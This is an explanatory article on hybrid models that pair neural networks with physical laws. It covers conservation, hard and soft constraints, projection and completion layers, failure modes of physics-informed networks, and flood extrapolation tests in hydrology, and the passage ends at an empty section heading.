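# Hybrid models of learned components and physical constraints: benefits, failures and verification

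## What is a hybrid model, and what counts as a physical constraint?

A hybrid model is a mathematical model that computes its output from a learned component, usually a neural network fitted to data, and a physics component, whose equations experts prescribe. Engineers and scientists build such models for systems they only partly understand. A chemical engineer knows that whatever mass enters a reactor must either leave it or stay inside, but may have no reliable formula for how fast the cells in the reactor grow. Samadi and Schuppert (2026), in *From Hybrid Mechanistic–Data-Driven Modeling Toward Neuro-Symbolic AI*, write that mass and energy balances usually specify what must be true, while the network learns the terms that are hard to derive from first principles. Hybrid modelling is also called grey-box or semi-parametric modelling. Current uses include weather forecasting, robotics,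 healthcare and the prediction of river flow.

A physical constraint is a condition on a model's output that comes from physics, such as the rule that water cannot appear from nowhere. Constraints differ in what they require and in how strictly a model enforces them.

### A river basin as a single store

The simplest model of a river basin needs two equations. It treats all the land that drains to one point on a river as a single store of water, like a bucket with a hole in it:

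dS/dt = P − ET − Q

Q = S/k

S is storage, the water in the basin expressed as a depth in millimetres over the whole area. P is precipitation. ET is evapotranspiration, the water that returns to the air from soil and plants. Q is the outflow through the river, and k is the recession parameter, which has units of time.

If S is 100 mm and k is 20 days, the river carries off 5 mm a day. With 10 mm of rain and 2 mm of evaporation that day, the store ends the day with 100 + 10 − 2 − 5 = 103 mm. Without rain or evaporation, storage and flow both shrink in proportion to e^(−t/k), so after 20 days the flow has dropped to 37% of its starting value. The smaller k is, the faster the river responds to rain. In an exercise in TU Delft's course text *Modeling rainfall-runoff*, the same storm produces a peak of 17.0 mm per hour when k is half an hour and 9.1 mm per hour when k is two hours. Typically,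 k is hours to a few days for storm runoff and weeks to months for flow fed by groundwater. For the Amazon above the Óbidos gauge, *Identification of a lumped, mass-conserving rainfall-discharge model* gives a draining time of 27.4 days.

The first equation is conservation of mass, but the second is a fairly crude assumption about how basins drain. *A distributed simple dynamical systems approach (dS2 v1.0)* (Buitink, Melsen and colleagues, 2020) starts from a looser version by Kirchner (2009), in which flow still depends on storage alone but the relation need not be linear. Kirchner's model worked surprisingly well in two small, wet catchments at Plynlimon in Wales, scoring above 0.95 on the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE). The NSE is one minus the ratio of the model's squared error to that of always predicting the mean flow, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the mean.

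### What training does

A parameter is an adjustable number in a formula, such as k. A neural network is also a formula with parameters, but it has thousands or millions of them, and they have no physical units. Each layer of the network multiplies its inputs by a table of weights, adds constants and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function (Rudolph, Kurz and Rakitsch, 2024, *Hybrid Modeling Design Patterns*). Stacked layers can approximate very complicated relations.

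Training means choosing the parameters. The modeller defines a loss function, which measures the error in the predictions as a single number, such as the average squared difference between predicted and measured flow. An algorithm then repeatedly calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss and adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower it.

A trained model's output depends on the training distribution, which is the range and frequency of conditions in the data. In *To bucket or not to bucket?*, Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2024) trained their models on British river records from October 1980 to December 1997 and tested them on records from the same basins for 1998 to 2008. A good score on this test is not yet evidence that the models would work for a storm heavier than any on record.

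River flow today may depend on snow that fell months ago, so a network for rivers needs memory. The usual choice is the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries a set of internal numbers, the cell states, from one time step to the next. At each step, "gates" control how much of each cell state to keep, how much new input to add and how much to pass on to the output. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues used an LSTM with 64 cell states that processed the preceding 365 days of weather. They liken each cell state to a bucket, except that an LSTM's gates vary with the weather and the network's previous state, while hydrologists usually hold a bucket's k constant. An ordinary LSTM is also not required to conserve water.

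### Ways of combining the two parts

Suppose the gauge records 7 mm on the day the single-store model predicts 5 mm. A modeller can add a network in any of several places to remove the 2 mm difference.

The least intrusive option leaves the physics unchanged and adds a learned correction r to its output, so that Q = S/k + r. Adombi (2025), in *Scientific machine learning in Hydrology*, reviews several river models of this type. In one, by Konapala and colleagues (2020), an LSTM learned the errors of a conventional hydrological model from five weather variables, and the gain was largest where the conventional model had done badly. However, the correction can add water that the store never released. With r at 2 mm, the flow is right, but the store has released only 5 mm and still begins the next day with 103 mm.

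Alternatively, the network supplies the physics parameters at each time step. If it lowers k to 14.3 days, the store releases 7 mm and keeps 101 mm, so the total amount of water is unchanged. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues tested this approach with a single store in 669 British basins. Their LSTM set k, within a range of 1 to 500, and a multiplier on evaporation. The median NSE was 0.59 for the store alone, 0.86 for the store with the LSTM, and 0.87 for an LSTM without a store. More elaborate versions use an LSTM to set the parameters of HBV, a standard rainfall-runoff model with separate stores for snow, soil and groundwater. *Distinct hydrologic response patterns and trends worldwide revealed by physics-embedded learning* (2025) runs sixteen copies of HBV in parallel to represent variation within a basin. *Process-Aware AI for Rainfall-Runoff Modeling* (2026) cautions that parameters that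 change at every step may compensate for faults in the physics and lose their physical meaning.

In a third arrangement, the network replaces one unknown term inside the differential equation. The modeller keeps dS/dt = P − ET − Q but drops the assumption Q = S/k and lets the network compute Q from storage and weather. The textbook case is the bioreactor, where the balances stay fixed and the network computes the cells' growth rate from concentration and temperature. *Hybrid modelling of a sugar boiling process* (2012) likewise uses a network to estimate a growth rate, which then enters a mass-balance equation. In hydrology, Li and colleagues (2023), whose work Adombi describes, replaced one to four processes of an existing model in this way.

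The physics output can also be an input to the network, which receives the 5 mm figure along with the weather and returns its own estimate. This is easy to do with old simulation code because training doesn't require backpropagating through it. But as Adombi points out, any error in the simulation enters the network's input. The network may also ignore the figure.

Finally, one can let the network predict everything and add a last layer that forces its output to obey a law. Suppose that on a day with 10 mm of rain, the network predicts 2 mm of evaporation, 7 mm of flow and a 4 mm rise in storage, which add up to 13 mm. A projection layer replaces these with the nearest values that add up to 10 mm, which are 1, 6 and 3. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* (2025) builds such a layer for mass and energy balances and applies it during both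 training and use. In the example, the layer changes the flow from the correct 7 mm to 6 mm, so enforcing the law can make a prediction less accurate, although training with the layer in place gives the network a chance to adapt to it. A related design, the mass-conserving LSTM, treats the cell states as water stores and uses the gates to divide and release the water, as *Advancing Mass-Conserving Deep Learning for Distributed Hydrologic Modeling* (2026) explains.

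Modellers combine these arrangements freely. Jiang and colleagues (2020), another of Adombi's cases, embedded a bucket model in a network and then added a second network after it to correct the predicted flow.

### Kinds of constraint

Conservation laws fix a total but not how it is divided. In a river basin, rain must equal evaporation plus outflow plus the change in storage. A model can satisfy this balance whether it sends all of a 10 mm rainfall to the river or none of it.

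Bounds rule out impossible values, such as negative storage or a negative depth of water in a channel. A conservation law does not imply these bounds. For example, if a modeller computes the single store in daily steps and allows k to fall below one day, the store releases more water than it holds, yet the water balance still closes.

A symmetry is a change that should not affect the result. Rotating a molecule in space does not alter its energy, so a model of that energy should return the same number before and after the rotation. The single store with a constant k has a symmetry in time, because the same storage and weather produce the same flow in 1985 and in 2005.

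Stability describes whether small errors grow or shrink over time. If two runs of the single store have the same rain and evaporation but different starting storage, subtracting one equation from the other shows that the difference in storage, D, obeys dD/dt = −D/k. This difference decays as e^(−t/k) when k is positive, but grows without limit when k is negative, even though the water balance still holds at every moment.

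Full equations of motion are the strictest constraint. For a stone thrown straight up without air resistance, Newton's law gives the height at time t as −½gt² + v₀t + h₀, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, v₀ the starting speed and h₀ the starting height. Once v₀ and h₀ are known, the equation determines the whole path and a network has nothing left to learn. Real hybrid models lie between this case and the conservation law alone, and the network learns whatever the equations don't determine.

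### Hard and soft constraints

The output satisfies a hard constraint by construction, for every input. With a soft constraint, training only penalizes violations. Both definitions rely on the constraint residual, the amount by which an output violates the condition. In the example with 10 mm of rain and 13 mm in the outputs, the residual is 3 mm.

To impose a soft constraint, the modeller adds the squared residual to the loss, multiplied by a weight λ. Physics-informed neural networks, the best-known example, do this with the residuals of differential equations. Suppose the balance implies a flow of 5 mm and the gauge reads 7 mm. The prediction y that minimises (y − 7)² + λ(y − 5)² is (7 + 5λ)/(1 + λ), which is 6 mm with λ = 1 and 5.2 mm with λ = 9. The violation shrinks as λ grows but never reaches zero as long as the data and the law disagree. Adombi notes a second limit, that the penalty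 stops acting once training ends. A model may then satisfy the physics on average and still drift over a long run as small errors compound. *Hard-Constrained Neural Networks with Physics-Embedded Architecture for Residual Dynamics Learning* (2025) gives this drift as its main objection to penalties. A network with physics only in its loss is not a hybrid model in the sense used here, because once trained, it computes its output without any physics component.

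The combinations differ in what they guarantee. For the single store, with N standing for the network:

| Combination | Flow | Water balance | Flow never negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction added to the output | S/k + r | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Network supplies k | S/k(t) | Hard | Hard, if k and S stay positive |
| Network replaces the outflow term | N(S, weather) | Hard | Hard only if N cannot return a negative number |
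| Physics output as an input | N(S/k, weather) | Not guaranteed | Hard only if N cannot return a negative number |
| Last layer that enforces the law | Corrected output of N | Hard | Hard, if the layer includes the bound |

A modeller can add a penalty to any row and so turn "not guaranteed" into "soft". Samadi and Schuppert would keep physical laws out of the learned part altogether, because how strictly a law is enforced should not depend on how much data is available, but they would let empirical rules change with the evidence. By that standard, the water balance should be a hard constraint and Q = S/k should not. The mathematics also allows the opposite choice, because a modeller can impose a false equation as strictly as a true one.

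### Early history and the two hopes

Chemical engineers were among the first to build hybrid models. In *Process Modeling using Structured Neural Networks*, Psichogios and Ungar (1992) joined a partial first-principles model to a network that estimated process parameters nobody could measure directly. On a bioreactor, the hybrid predicted with less error than a network alone, according to *Partial observations and conservation laws* (2019). Thompson and Kramer soon did similar work on penicillin fermentation with sparse and noisy data, and Rico-Martínez, Anderson and Kevrekidis extended the grey-box approach to continuous time. Among the later deep-learning versions, *Data-Centric Engineering* (2021) singles out neural ordinary differential equations, introduced in 2018, which place a standard equation solver inside the network. Physics-informed neural networks followed in 2019, and *Differentiable,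 learnable, regionalized process-based models with physical outputs* (2022) made the hydrological model HBV trainable together with a network.

The 1992 abstract already expresses the two hopes that still motivate the field. The first is that hybrid models will be reliable outside the range of their data. Psichogios and Ungar claimed that their model extrapolated much more accurately than a plain network. If a storm fills the single store to 300 mm when the record never exceeded 150 mm, Q = S/k still gives an outflow of 15 mm a day. That answer is right only if a soaked basin still drains according to the same equation, and Rudolph and colleagues state the same condition for first-principles models in general.

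The other hoped-for benefit is interpretability. S and k have units and a meaning, so a hydrologist can compare S with measured soil moisture, or object to a k of three days in a basin whose river takes a month to subside. This helps only if the prediction depends on those quantities. Takeishi (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation*, warns that a flexible enough network may fit all the data by itself and leave the physics unused. A model's design does not guarantee either benefit, so both need to be tested.

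## How is a constraint built in so that the network cannot break it?

A neural network can return any numbers, so a hard constraint needs a fixed calculation that turns those numbers into permitted ones. Completion computes some of the outputs from the constraint equations. Projection corrects an output that breaks the constraint. Parametrisation has the network predict another quantity, such as an energy, from which only permitted outputs can be calculated. All three methods guarantee the constraint even when the network's weights are random, because the fixed calculation enforces it.

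### Completion

In the earlier example with 10 mm of rain, the network predicted 2 mm of evaporation, 7 mm of flow and a 4 mm rise in storage. With completion, the network predicts only the evaporation and the flow. The model then calculates the rise from the water balance, 10 − 2 − 7 = 1 mm, so the balance closes whatever the network predicts.

Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues (2021), in *Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems*, did this on a larger scale. Clouds are too small for a climate model's grid, so the model needs a separate estimate of how they move heat and water up and down within each column of air. Their network makes this estimate from 304 numbers that describe the column, and its 218 outputs must obey four conservation laws. In general, with p outputs and n independent linear equations, the network predicts p − n outputs, here 214, and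 n fixed layers solve for the rest:

1. The balance of shortwave radiation (sunlight) gives the net flux at the surface, which is the flux at the top of the atmosphere minus what the 30 levels of the column absorb.
2. The balance of longwave radiation (heat radiation) gives the net longwave flux at the surface in the same way.
3. The water balance gives the change in humidity at the lowest level, from evaporation, precipitation and the changes at all other levels.
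4. The energy balance gives the change in temperature at the lowest level.

The energy balance has to come last because it contains the three values that the other layers have just computed.

A modeller can choose which outputs to complete, but the choice must work for every input. *HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) gives a case where no choice does. Suppose the outputs y₁ and y₂ must satisfy x·y₁ + (x − 1)·y₂ = 1. This equation does not determine y₁ at x = 0 or y₂ at x = 1. Even near these points, completion magnifies errors. Completing y₁ requires dividing by x, so at x = 0.01 an error in y₂ produces an error 99 times as large in y₁.

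### Projection

A projection layer is simplest for a single linear inequality a·y ≤ b, where y is the list of outputs and a the list of coefficients. A short formula then gives the nearest permitted point:

P(y) = y − a · max(0, a·y − b) / ‖a‖²

If y already satisfies the inequality, the maximum is zero and y doesn't change. Otherwise the formula moves y perpendicularly onto the boundary. Taking the dot product with a gives a·P(y) = a·y − (a·y − b) = b, which confirms that P(y) lies on the boundary.

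In an example from Min and Azizan, the first output must be at least x times the second. In the form above, this constraint has a = [−1; x] and b = 0. Because a contains x, the constraint's boundary changes with the input. At x = 1 the network returns [3; 5], which violates the constraint. Since a·y = 2 and ‖a‖² = 2, the layer subtracts exactly one multiple of a, giving [3; 5] − [−1; 1] = [4; 4].

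With several inequalities, the nearest permitted point usually has no such formula, and solving an optimisation problem for every input at every training step is slow. Min and Azizan therefore settle for a permitted point that may not be the nearest. Their method, HardNet-Aff, handles constraints of the form b_l(x) ≤ A(x)y ≤ b_u(x). Each row of the matrix A defines one combination of outputs, with a lower and an upper limit that can both depend on the input. The correction is

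P(y) = y + A⁺ [max(0, b_l − Ay) − max(0, Ay − b_u)], with A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹

Since A times A⁺ is the identity matrix, any combination that was out of range moves exactly to the limit it had crossed, and any combination already in range keeps its value. Setting the two limits equal turns the inequality into an equation.

The method rests on two assumptions. The constraints must be feasible, meaning that for each input at least one output satisfies them all. A(x) must also have full row rank, meaning that no row is a combination of the others, so there can't be more rows than outputs. HardNet-Aff therefore does not apply to some ordinary physical problems, such as dividing rain into evaporation, flow and groundwater recharge, none of which can be negative. The three bounds and the fixed total make four rows for three outputs. For such cases Min and Azizan propose a general solver that finds the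 nearest point in any convex set, a set that contains the line segment between any two of its points.

The universal-approximation theorem for HardNet-Aff shows that enforcing the constraints does not leave a network too rigid to represent a true function that satisfies them. If plain networks can approximate every continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and A(x) varies continuously, then networks with the correction layer can approximate every such function that satisfies the constraints as closely as desired. The proof shows that the correction multiplies the error by at most a fixed constant, so a raw network that is close enough to the true function stays close after correction. The theorem guarantees that good weights exist, but not that training will find them, and it gives no guarantee when the real system breaks the constraint.

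Min and Azizan also tested the layer on a curve with different limits in different regions. They trained on 50 points between −1.2 and 1.2 and tested from −2 to 2. The mean squared error was 0.16 with HardNet-Aff, 1.85 for a plain network and 2.36 for a network with a penalty. However, the limits already provided much of the information needed to predict the curve. At x = 2, for instance, the true value was −2 and the upper limit was −1.5. When the training points covered the whole range, the plain network did slightly better, with an error of 0.04 against 0.06 for HardNet-Aff. The gain therefore came from the information the limits provided where there were no training data.

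### Parametrisation

The simplest parametrisations are functions applied at the end of the network. A sigmoid keeps a value between two limits. A softmax turns any set of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1, so multiplying three such fractions by 10 mm of rain gives three non-negative amounts that total 10 mm. This takes one line of code and solves the division of rain that HardNet-Aff could not handle.

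A more elaborate version conserves energy. If a network directly predicts the forces on a set of particles, those forces may create energy. For example, the force (−y, x) on a particle in a plane always points counterclockwise along the circle around the origin, so it does 2π units of work each time the particle goes counterclockwise round the unit circle. The particle returns to its starting point with more energy each time.

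To exclude this, the network returns a single number, the potential energy E(q), as a function of the positions q. The modeller then computes the force as F = −∇E, using the same automatic differentiation that training needs anyway. With mass m and velocity v, Newton's law says m dv/dt = F, so the total energy H = ½m‖v‖² + E(q) changes at the rate

dH/dt = v·F + ∇E·v = v·(−∇E + ∇E) = 0

The result holds whatever the network has learned, as long as E is smooth and depends only on the positions. If E depends only on the distances between the particles, rotating or shifting the whole system leaves E unchanged. The forces then add up to zero, so momentum is conserved too.

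But the network can conserve the wrong energy. If it makes a spring 21% too stiff, the mass on the spring will oscillate with a period about 9% too short and never lose any energy. A real spring loses energy to friction, so the constraint would be false for it unless the modeller added a friction term.

### What enforcement does to the error

One can calculate how much of a network's error a constraint removes. Let the true output y* satisfy the linear equations Cy* = d, and let the network predict y* + e. The error e splits into two perpendicular parts, v and w. The part v is a linear combination of the rows of C and causes the entire violation. The part w satisfies Cw = 0, so checking the equations cannot detect it.

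Orthogonal projection makes a prediction y satisfy the linear equations Cy = d by subtracting Cᵀ(CCᵀ)⁻¹(Cy − d) from it. The prediction's error e is the sum of v, which lies in the row space of C, and w, which is orthogonal to that space, so Cw = 0. Because the true values satisfy the equations, Cy − d = Ce = Cv. The projection therefore subtracts exactly v and leaves an error of w. By Pythagoras, ‖e‖² = ‖v‖² + ‖w‖², so the squared error falls by ‖v‖² and cannot rise.

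Suppose a model predicts three outputs whose sum is known, with independent errors of mean zero and variance 1. The expected total squared error depends on the treatment:

- The raw prediction has an error of 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.
- Projection subtracts the average of the three errors from each output. That average has variance 1/3, so the step removes 3 × 1/3 = 1 and leaves 2.
- Completion after training keeps the first two outputs and computes the third from the sum. The third error is then −(e₁ + e₂), with variance 2, and the total is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4.

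Completion thus enforces the law exactly but makes the prediction worse than no enforcement. With p outputs and one known sum, the totals are p without enforcement, p − 1 with projection and 2(p − 1) with completion. The gain from projection shrinks quickly as outputs are added. For the climate network, with four laws and 218 outputs, it would be less than 2% if all errors were independent and equally large.

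Errors are seldom so evenly spread. In the rain example, suppose the true values were 2, 7 and 1 mm and the network predicted 2, 7 and 4, a squared error of 9. Projection gives 1, 6 and 3, which lowers the squared error to 6 but makes evaporation and flow worse. Completing the storage term gives the exact answer. If the errors are independent, completing the third output beats the raw prediction whenever the variance of its error exceeds the sum of the other two variances. It is therefore sensible to complete the output that the network predicts worst.

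All of this assumes that the constraint is true and that the measurements in it are accurate. If 13 mm of rain fell but the gauge recorded 10, the prediction of 2, 7 and 4 mm may have been right, in which case projection makes each value 1 mm too low.

Min and Azizan prove a similar result for inequalities. Moving a prediction to the nearest point of a convex set never takes it further from a true value in that set. HardNet-Aff can take it further away because it does not always choose the nearest point. Suppose evaporation can be at most 3 mm, evaporation and flow together can be at most 10 mm, and the network predicts 5 mm of evaporation and 2 mm of flow. The nearest permitted point is 3 and 2. HardNet-Aff returns 3 and 4 because it preserves the total of 7 mm, which was already within the limit. If the true values are 3 and 1, moving to the nearest point reduces the squared error from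 5 to 1, while HardNet-Aff increases it to 9.

### Training with the layer in place

A modeller can add completion to a trained network or train the network with the completion layer attached. In the example with three outputs, a network trained without the layer minimises e₁² + e₂², which does not discourage errors of the same sign. With the layer attached, the loss also includes the squared error of the completed output, (e₁ + e₂)², so training favours errors that offset each other. If e₁ and e₂ each keep variance 1 but have a correlation of −½, the error of the completed output also has variance 1, and the three variances add up to 3, instead of 4 for uncorrelated errors. With projection, the advantage of training with the layer attached is that the network no longer has to fit the part of the error that the layer removes anyway.

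With unlimited data and a large enough network, the layer would have nothing to correct if the constraint were a linear equation. Training on squared error would lead the network to predict the average outcome for each input, and an average of outcomes that all satisfy a linear equation also satisfies it.

In the climate experiment, a practical network fell far short of this ideal. Beucler and colleagues simulated two years on a planet covered by ocean, then trained on 42 million samples from the first year and tested on 42 million from the second. Each sample described one column of air at one moment. Their best unconstrained network had a root-mean-square violation of about 9.5 watts per square metre, larger than that of a simple linear regression. For comparison, *Achieving Conservation of Energy in Neural Network Emulators for Climate Modeling* (Beucler, Rasp and colleagues, 2019) puts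 the warming effect of carbon dioxide at around 1 watt per square metre. Violations in single columns may partly cancel over the globe, however.

The network with completion layers had violations near 10⁻⁹ %, and its mean squared error was slightly higher than the unconstrained network's, by no more than 3%. The error in the column's total heating fell, but the errors at individual levels generally did not. This is expected from the decomposition, because the energy balance gives information only about the total.

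The completed outputs had systematically larger errors. When Beucler and colleagues completed the humidity and temperature changes at a different level, the extra error moved to that level. They removed most of it by giving the completed outputs about twice the normal weight in the loss, but with a weight of 20, the overall mean squared error rose from around 150 to 240 W² m⁻⁴ (the unit for all the climate errors below).

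They also compared five networks trained through the layers with five of the same architecture that received the completion step only after training. Overall errors again differed by less than 3%. Of the ten completed humidity and temperature outputs, nine were more accurate with training through the layers, and in the best case the squared error was 44 instead of 240. Part of this gain comes from the extra weight, which can only affect training if the completed outputs are computed during it.

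A correction layer can also block learning. Suppose an output may not exceed 0.9, its target is 0.5 and the raw network returns 1.2. The layer returns 0.9, as it would for a raw value of 1.1. A small change in the weights therefore doesn't affect the corrected output, so its error produces no gradient to lower the raw value. Min and Azizan reproduced this with a single training example and a small learning rate. Adding a second example or using a larger learning rate allowed the network to learn. They consider the problem rare with ordinary batches of data. If it occurs, they suggest training without the layer for the first few rounds.

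### What a penalty costs

A soft constraint avoids all of this machinery, but its violations never quite disappear. Beucler and colleagues trained further networks with a loss in which the squared violation had weight α and the prediction error had weight 1 − α. As α rose, the violations fell and the prediction error grew. With α at 0.99, the prediction error was about 380, more than twice that of the unconstrained network, and the mean squared violation was still 3. Their 2019 study, which used three months of simulation for training, shows the same pattern:

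| Network | Mean squared error (W² m⁻⁴) | Mean squared violation (W² m⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 156 | 458 |
| Penalty, α = 0.01 | 154 | 125 |
| Penalty, α = 0.5 | 177 | 5 |
| Completion | 169 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

In this experiment, a very small penalty cut the violation by almost three quarters without reducing accuracy. At α = 0.5, the penalty gave lower accuracy and a larger violation than completion. The laws were only four linear equations, and the network had plenty of data to learn from.

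### Physics-informed neural networks

A physics-informed neural network, or PINN, relies on the penalty far more heavily. The network takes a position x and a time t, returns an estimate û(x, t) of the solution to a differential equation, and often trains without any measurements. A standard test is the convection equation ∂u/∂t + β ∂u/∂x = 0, which moves a pattern sideways at speed β without changing its shape. If the pattern starts as sin x, the exact solution is sin(x − βt). The loss is

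mean of (û(x, 0) − sin x)² + boundary term + λ · mean of (∂û/∂t + β ∂û/∂x)²

The first mean is taken over points at the starting time, and the last over collocation points, which the modeller scatters over the whole range of x and t.

In *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021) found that penalizing the equation's residual in the loss works for slow convection, but that the relative error is almost 100% once the convection speed β exceeds 10, even after extensive tuning. In a test with reaction and diffusion, the error reached 93%. A wrong answer can have a low loss. Any constant satisfies the convection equation exactly, so a network can match sin x at the start, drop to zero before the first collocation points and stay there. The drop violates the equation badly but adds nothing to the loss, which includes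 the residual only at the collocation points.

Krishnapriyan and colleagues showed that the network could represent the solution and attributed the failure to the optimisation, which the penalty made harder. One of their remedies starts with a small β and raises it during training. The other trains on successive short time segments instead of the whole period at once. These remedies lowered the error by up to one or two orders of magnitude. A year earlier, *Understanding and mitigating gradient pathologies in physics-informed neural networks* (2020) had traced failures to stiffness in the training dynamics and proposed rebalancing the terms of the loss during training.

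Researchers still disagree about the cause. *ProPINN* (2025) attributes the failures to the network architecture, in which gradients at different points are too weakly correlated for the correct solution to spread inwards from the boundary. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FP64 is All You Need*, attribute them to 32-bit arithmetic. The usual optimiser, L-BFGS, stops when its progress per step falls below a tolerance, and in 32-bit arithmetic the default tolerance is about as large as the rounding error. They switched a failed convection network to 64-bit arithmetic and continued training for 2,000 iterations. The loss fell further and the solution error dropped steeply, so the optimiser had stopped too early and was not trapped.

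In *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, Andersen and Matsubara (2026) offer a third explanation. They plotted the residual between the collocation points and found that a failed network satisfies the equation at those points but violates it between them. On a wave equation, Xu and colleagues had reported success with 64-bit arithmetic and 10,201 points. When Andersen and Matsubara repeated the test with 144 points, the network failed. It succeeded on the same 144 points when they added a loss term that penalises steep changes in the residual. They do not attribute every failure to overfitting. On the Allen–Cahn equation, which has sharp fronts, the residual stayed high at both training points and new points, and higher precision did solve the problem.

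In *Neither Precision Nor Architecture Alone*, He and Yuan (2026) ran a controlled comparison on convection with β = 50. They ran each setting from five random starts and counted a relative error below 5% as success. A plain network succeeded in none of the five runs with 32-bit arithmetic and in one with 64-bit. A state-space model succeeded in none at either precision. After adding a loss term that makes the state-space model's predictions for overlapping time sequences agree, it succeeded in two runs with 32-bit arithmetic and three with 64-bit.

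These counts understate how much higher precision helped. With 32-bit arithmetic, the plain network's errors were between 80% and 101%. With 64-bit arithmetic, four of the five were between 4.5% and 8%, and one remained at 74%. Higher precision therefore fixed most of the failures, but not reliably or to high accuracy. He and Yuan did not test Andersen and Matsubara's smoothing term, so it is too early to call that term a general fix. Andersen and Matsubara's plots do already justify measuring the residual at points not used in training, because a low training loss is no evidence that the equation holds at other points.

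### Limits of a hard guarantee

Hard constraints hold only to within the computer's rounding error, but this is the smallest of the problems with them. In 32-bit arithmetic, the relative rounding error of one operation is at most about 6 × 10⁻⁸. For a store of 100 mm, that is 0.000006 mm per step. Even if every daily error had the same sign, the total after a century would be only 0.2 mm.

Discretisation matters more, because the computer enforces a law over finite steps and levels, while in nature the law holds continuously. The climate network conserves sums over 30 levels, which only approximate integrals over height. The proof above for energy-based forces assumes continuous time. Consider a mass on a spring, with mass and stiffness both equal to 1. The simplest simulation method updates position and velocity using their current rates of change over a step h, which multiplies the energy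 by 1 + h² at each step. With h = 0.1, the energy doubles after about 70 steps, even though the forces come from a valid energy. Integrators designed for such systems keep the energy error bounded, so the modeller has to choose the integrator as carefully as the network.

Nonlinear constraints are harder to enforce. Beucler and colleagues handled one case by changing variables. Their conservation laws are linear in specific humidity, the mass of vapour per mass of air, but strongly nonlinear in relative humidity, which they preferred as an input. They converted relative to specific humidity, applied completion and converted back. The mean squared violation was 0.0002, compared with 3,800 for a network with the conversions but no completion. The prediction error was about 1.5 times that of a plain network, and nearly all of this increase came from the conversions. The approach requires a formula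 that converts in both directions, and many nonlinear laws have no such formula.

When the equation is nonlinear, there is also no guarantee that projection won't increase the error. Suppose a particle in a plane must have speed 1, so its velocity lies on a circle. The true velocity is (1, 0) and the network predicts (−0.1, 0). The nearest point on the circle is (−1, 0), so projection increases the error from 1.1 to 2.

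Where no formula exists, a layer has to search for a permitted point step by step, and the guarantee depends on when the search stops. A solver that halves the residual at each iteration still leaves 0.003 mm of a 3 mm violation after ten iterations, and some solvers converge much more slowly or not at all. Min and Azizan compared their formula, HardNet-Aff, with DC3, an earlier method that reduces violations of inequalities by a limited number of gradient steps. DC3 satisfied all 100 constraints in a set of optimisation problems. But when it was used to steer a simulated vehicle around two obstacles, its largest violation was 6.86, almost the same as the 6.92 with a simple penalty, while HardNet-Aff had no violations. A layer that searches in this way should report its residual for every prediction. If the model uses the output regardless of the residual, the constraint is only soft.

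## Does built-in physics help in new conditions and over long runs?

A hard constraint based on a law that holds everywhere still rules out some wrong predictions outside the training distribution, but it doesn't determine which of the remaining predictions is right. Suppose the single store contains 100 mm of water when a storm brings 100 mm of rain in one day, twice the heaviest rain on record. With 2 mm of evaporation, the water balance and the rule that storage cannot be negative limit flow to between 0 and 198 mm, so a model that satisfies both could still predict 5 mm or 150 mm.

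The value within that range has to come from something else, either an equation such as Q = S/k, which may fail in such a large storm, or a network trained on smaller storms. Projection removes only the part of an error that violates the law, and the other part can grow as conditions change.

In a long simulation, the model's outputs become its next inputs, so it can drift out of the training distribution even when external conditions have not changed.

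### Floods larger than any in the training data

Frame and colleagues found in 2022 that an LSTM did better than process-based models, which consist only of prescribed equations, on floods beyond the training data. Many hydrologists had expected networks to do worse. *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model* (Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues, 2025) describes this result and repeats the test with a slightly different division of the data and an added hybrid model.

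Acuña Espinoza and colleagues used 34 years of daily records from 531 basins in the United States. For each river they estimated the 5-year flood, a flow that the annual maximum exceeds in one year out of five on average. Years in which the river rose above this level went into the test set, and the other years could be used for training. Across all basins, this gave 9,489 years for training and 3,429 for testing. The remaining 5,136 years served as buffers, because the LSTM takes in 365 days of weather at a time and would otherwise have received some of the test data during training.

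They compared an LSTM, the hybrid described earlier and HBV alone. The LSTM's prediction was the median of five training runs. In the hybrid, an LSTM sets the parameters of sixteen parallel copies of HBV. They calibrated the standalone HBV separately for each basin. Over the whole test period, the median NSE was 0.75 for the LSTM, 0.71 for the hybrid and 0.64 for HBV.

The flood peaks test extrapolation most directly. The LSTM had slightly lower errors for peaks with return periods of up to 25 years, but it and the hybrid were about equal for rarer floods. When Acuña Espinoza and colleagues repeated the training from five random starts, the hybrid more often had the lower median error in these rarer categories, but the differences were smaller than the variation between starts. None of the three models reproduced the rarest peaks satisfactorily, with errors close to 60%.

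The models have similar scores but different causes of error. An LSTM of this kind computes the flow as a constant plus a weighted sum of internal values between −1 and 1, so its prediction has a maximum, however much rain falls. Here the maximum was 83.9 mm per day, and the highest flow the LSTM predicted was 78.9 mm per day. In a group of wet basins in the Pacific Northwest, the hybrid did better than the LSTM on floods with return periods above 100 years. Seven of the ten basins with the largest errors in that group had floods above the LSTM's maximum.

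The hybrid has no such maximum. Its stores can hold any amount of water, and it must account for all the rain because it conserves mass. But HBV sends all water through a store that drains in proportion to its contents, with no direct route from the land surface to the river. The LSTM tended to do better in dry basins, where rain from a short, violent storm can run straight off the ground. During intense storms, one of the parameters that the network adjusts daily also reached the limit of its allowed range, so the hybrid could not adapt further.

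The hybrid had a different problem in two Oregon basins, where more water flowed past the stream gauge than the rainfall record contained. Rain gauges may have missed part of the storm. If so, the hard water balance prevented the hybrid from predicting the correct flow, whereas an LSTM can learn to compensate for a systematic error in its inputs. Melting snow could also explain the extra water, which would point to a fault in HBV's snow equations.

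The water balance therefore helped in this test specifically by removing a ceiling that the LSTM's output layer puts on predicted flow. A different output layer might remove it without any physics. The ceiling was also lower than it would be in practice, because the test left the largest floods out of training, which no flood forecaster would do.

### Doses and patients outside the training range

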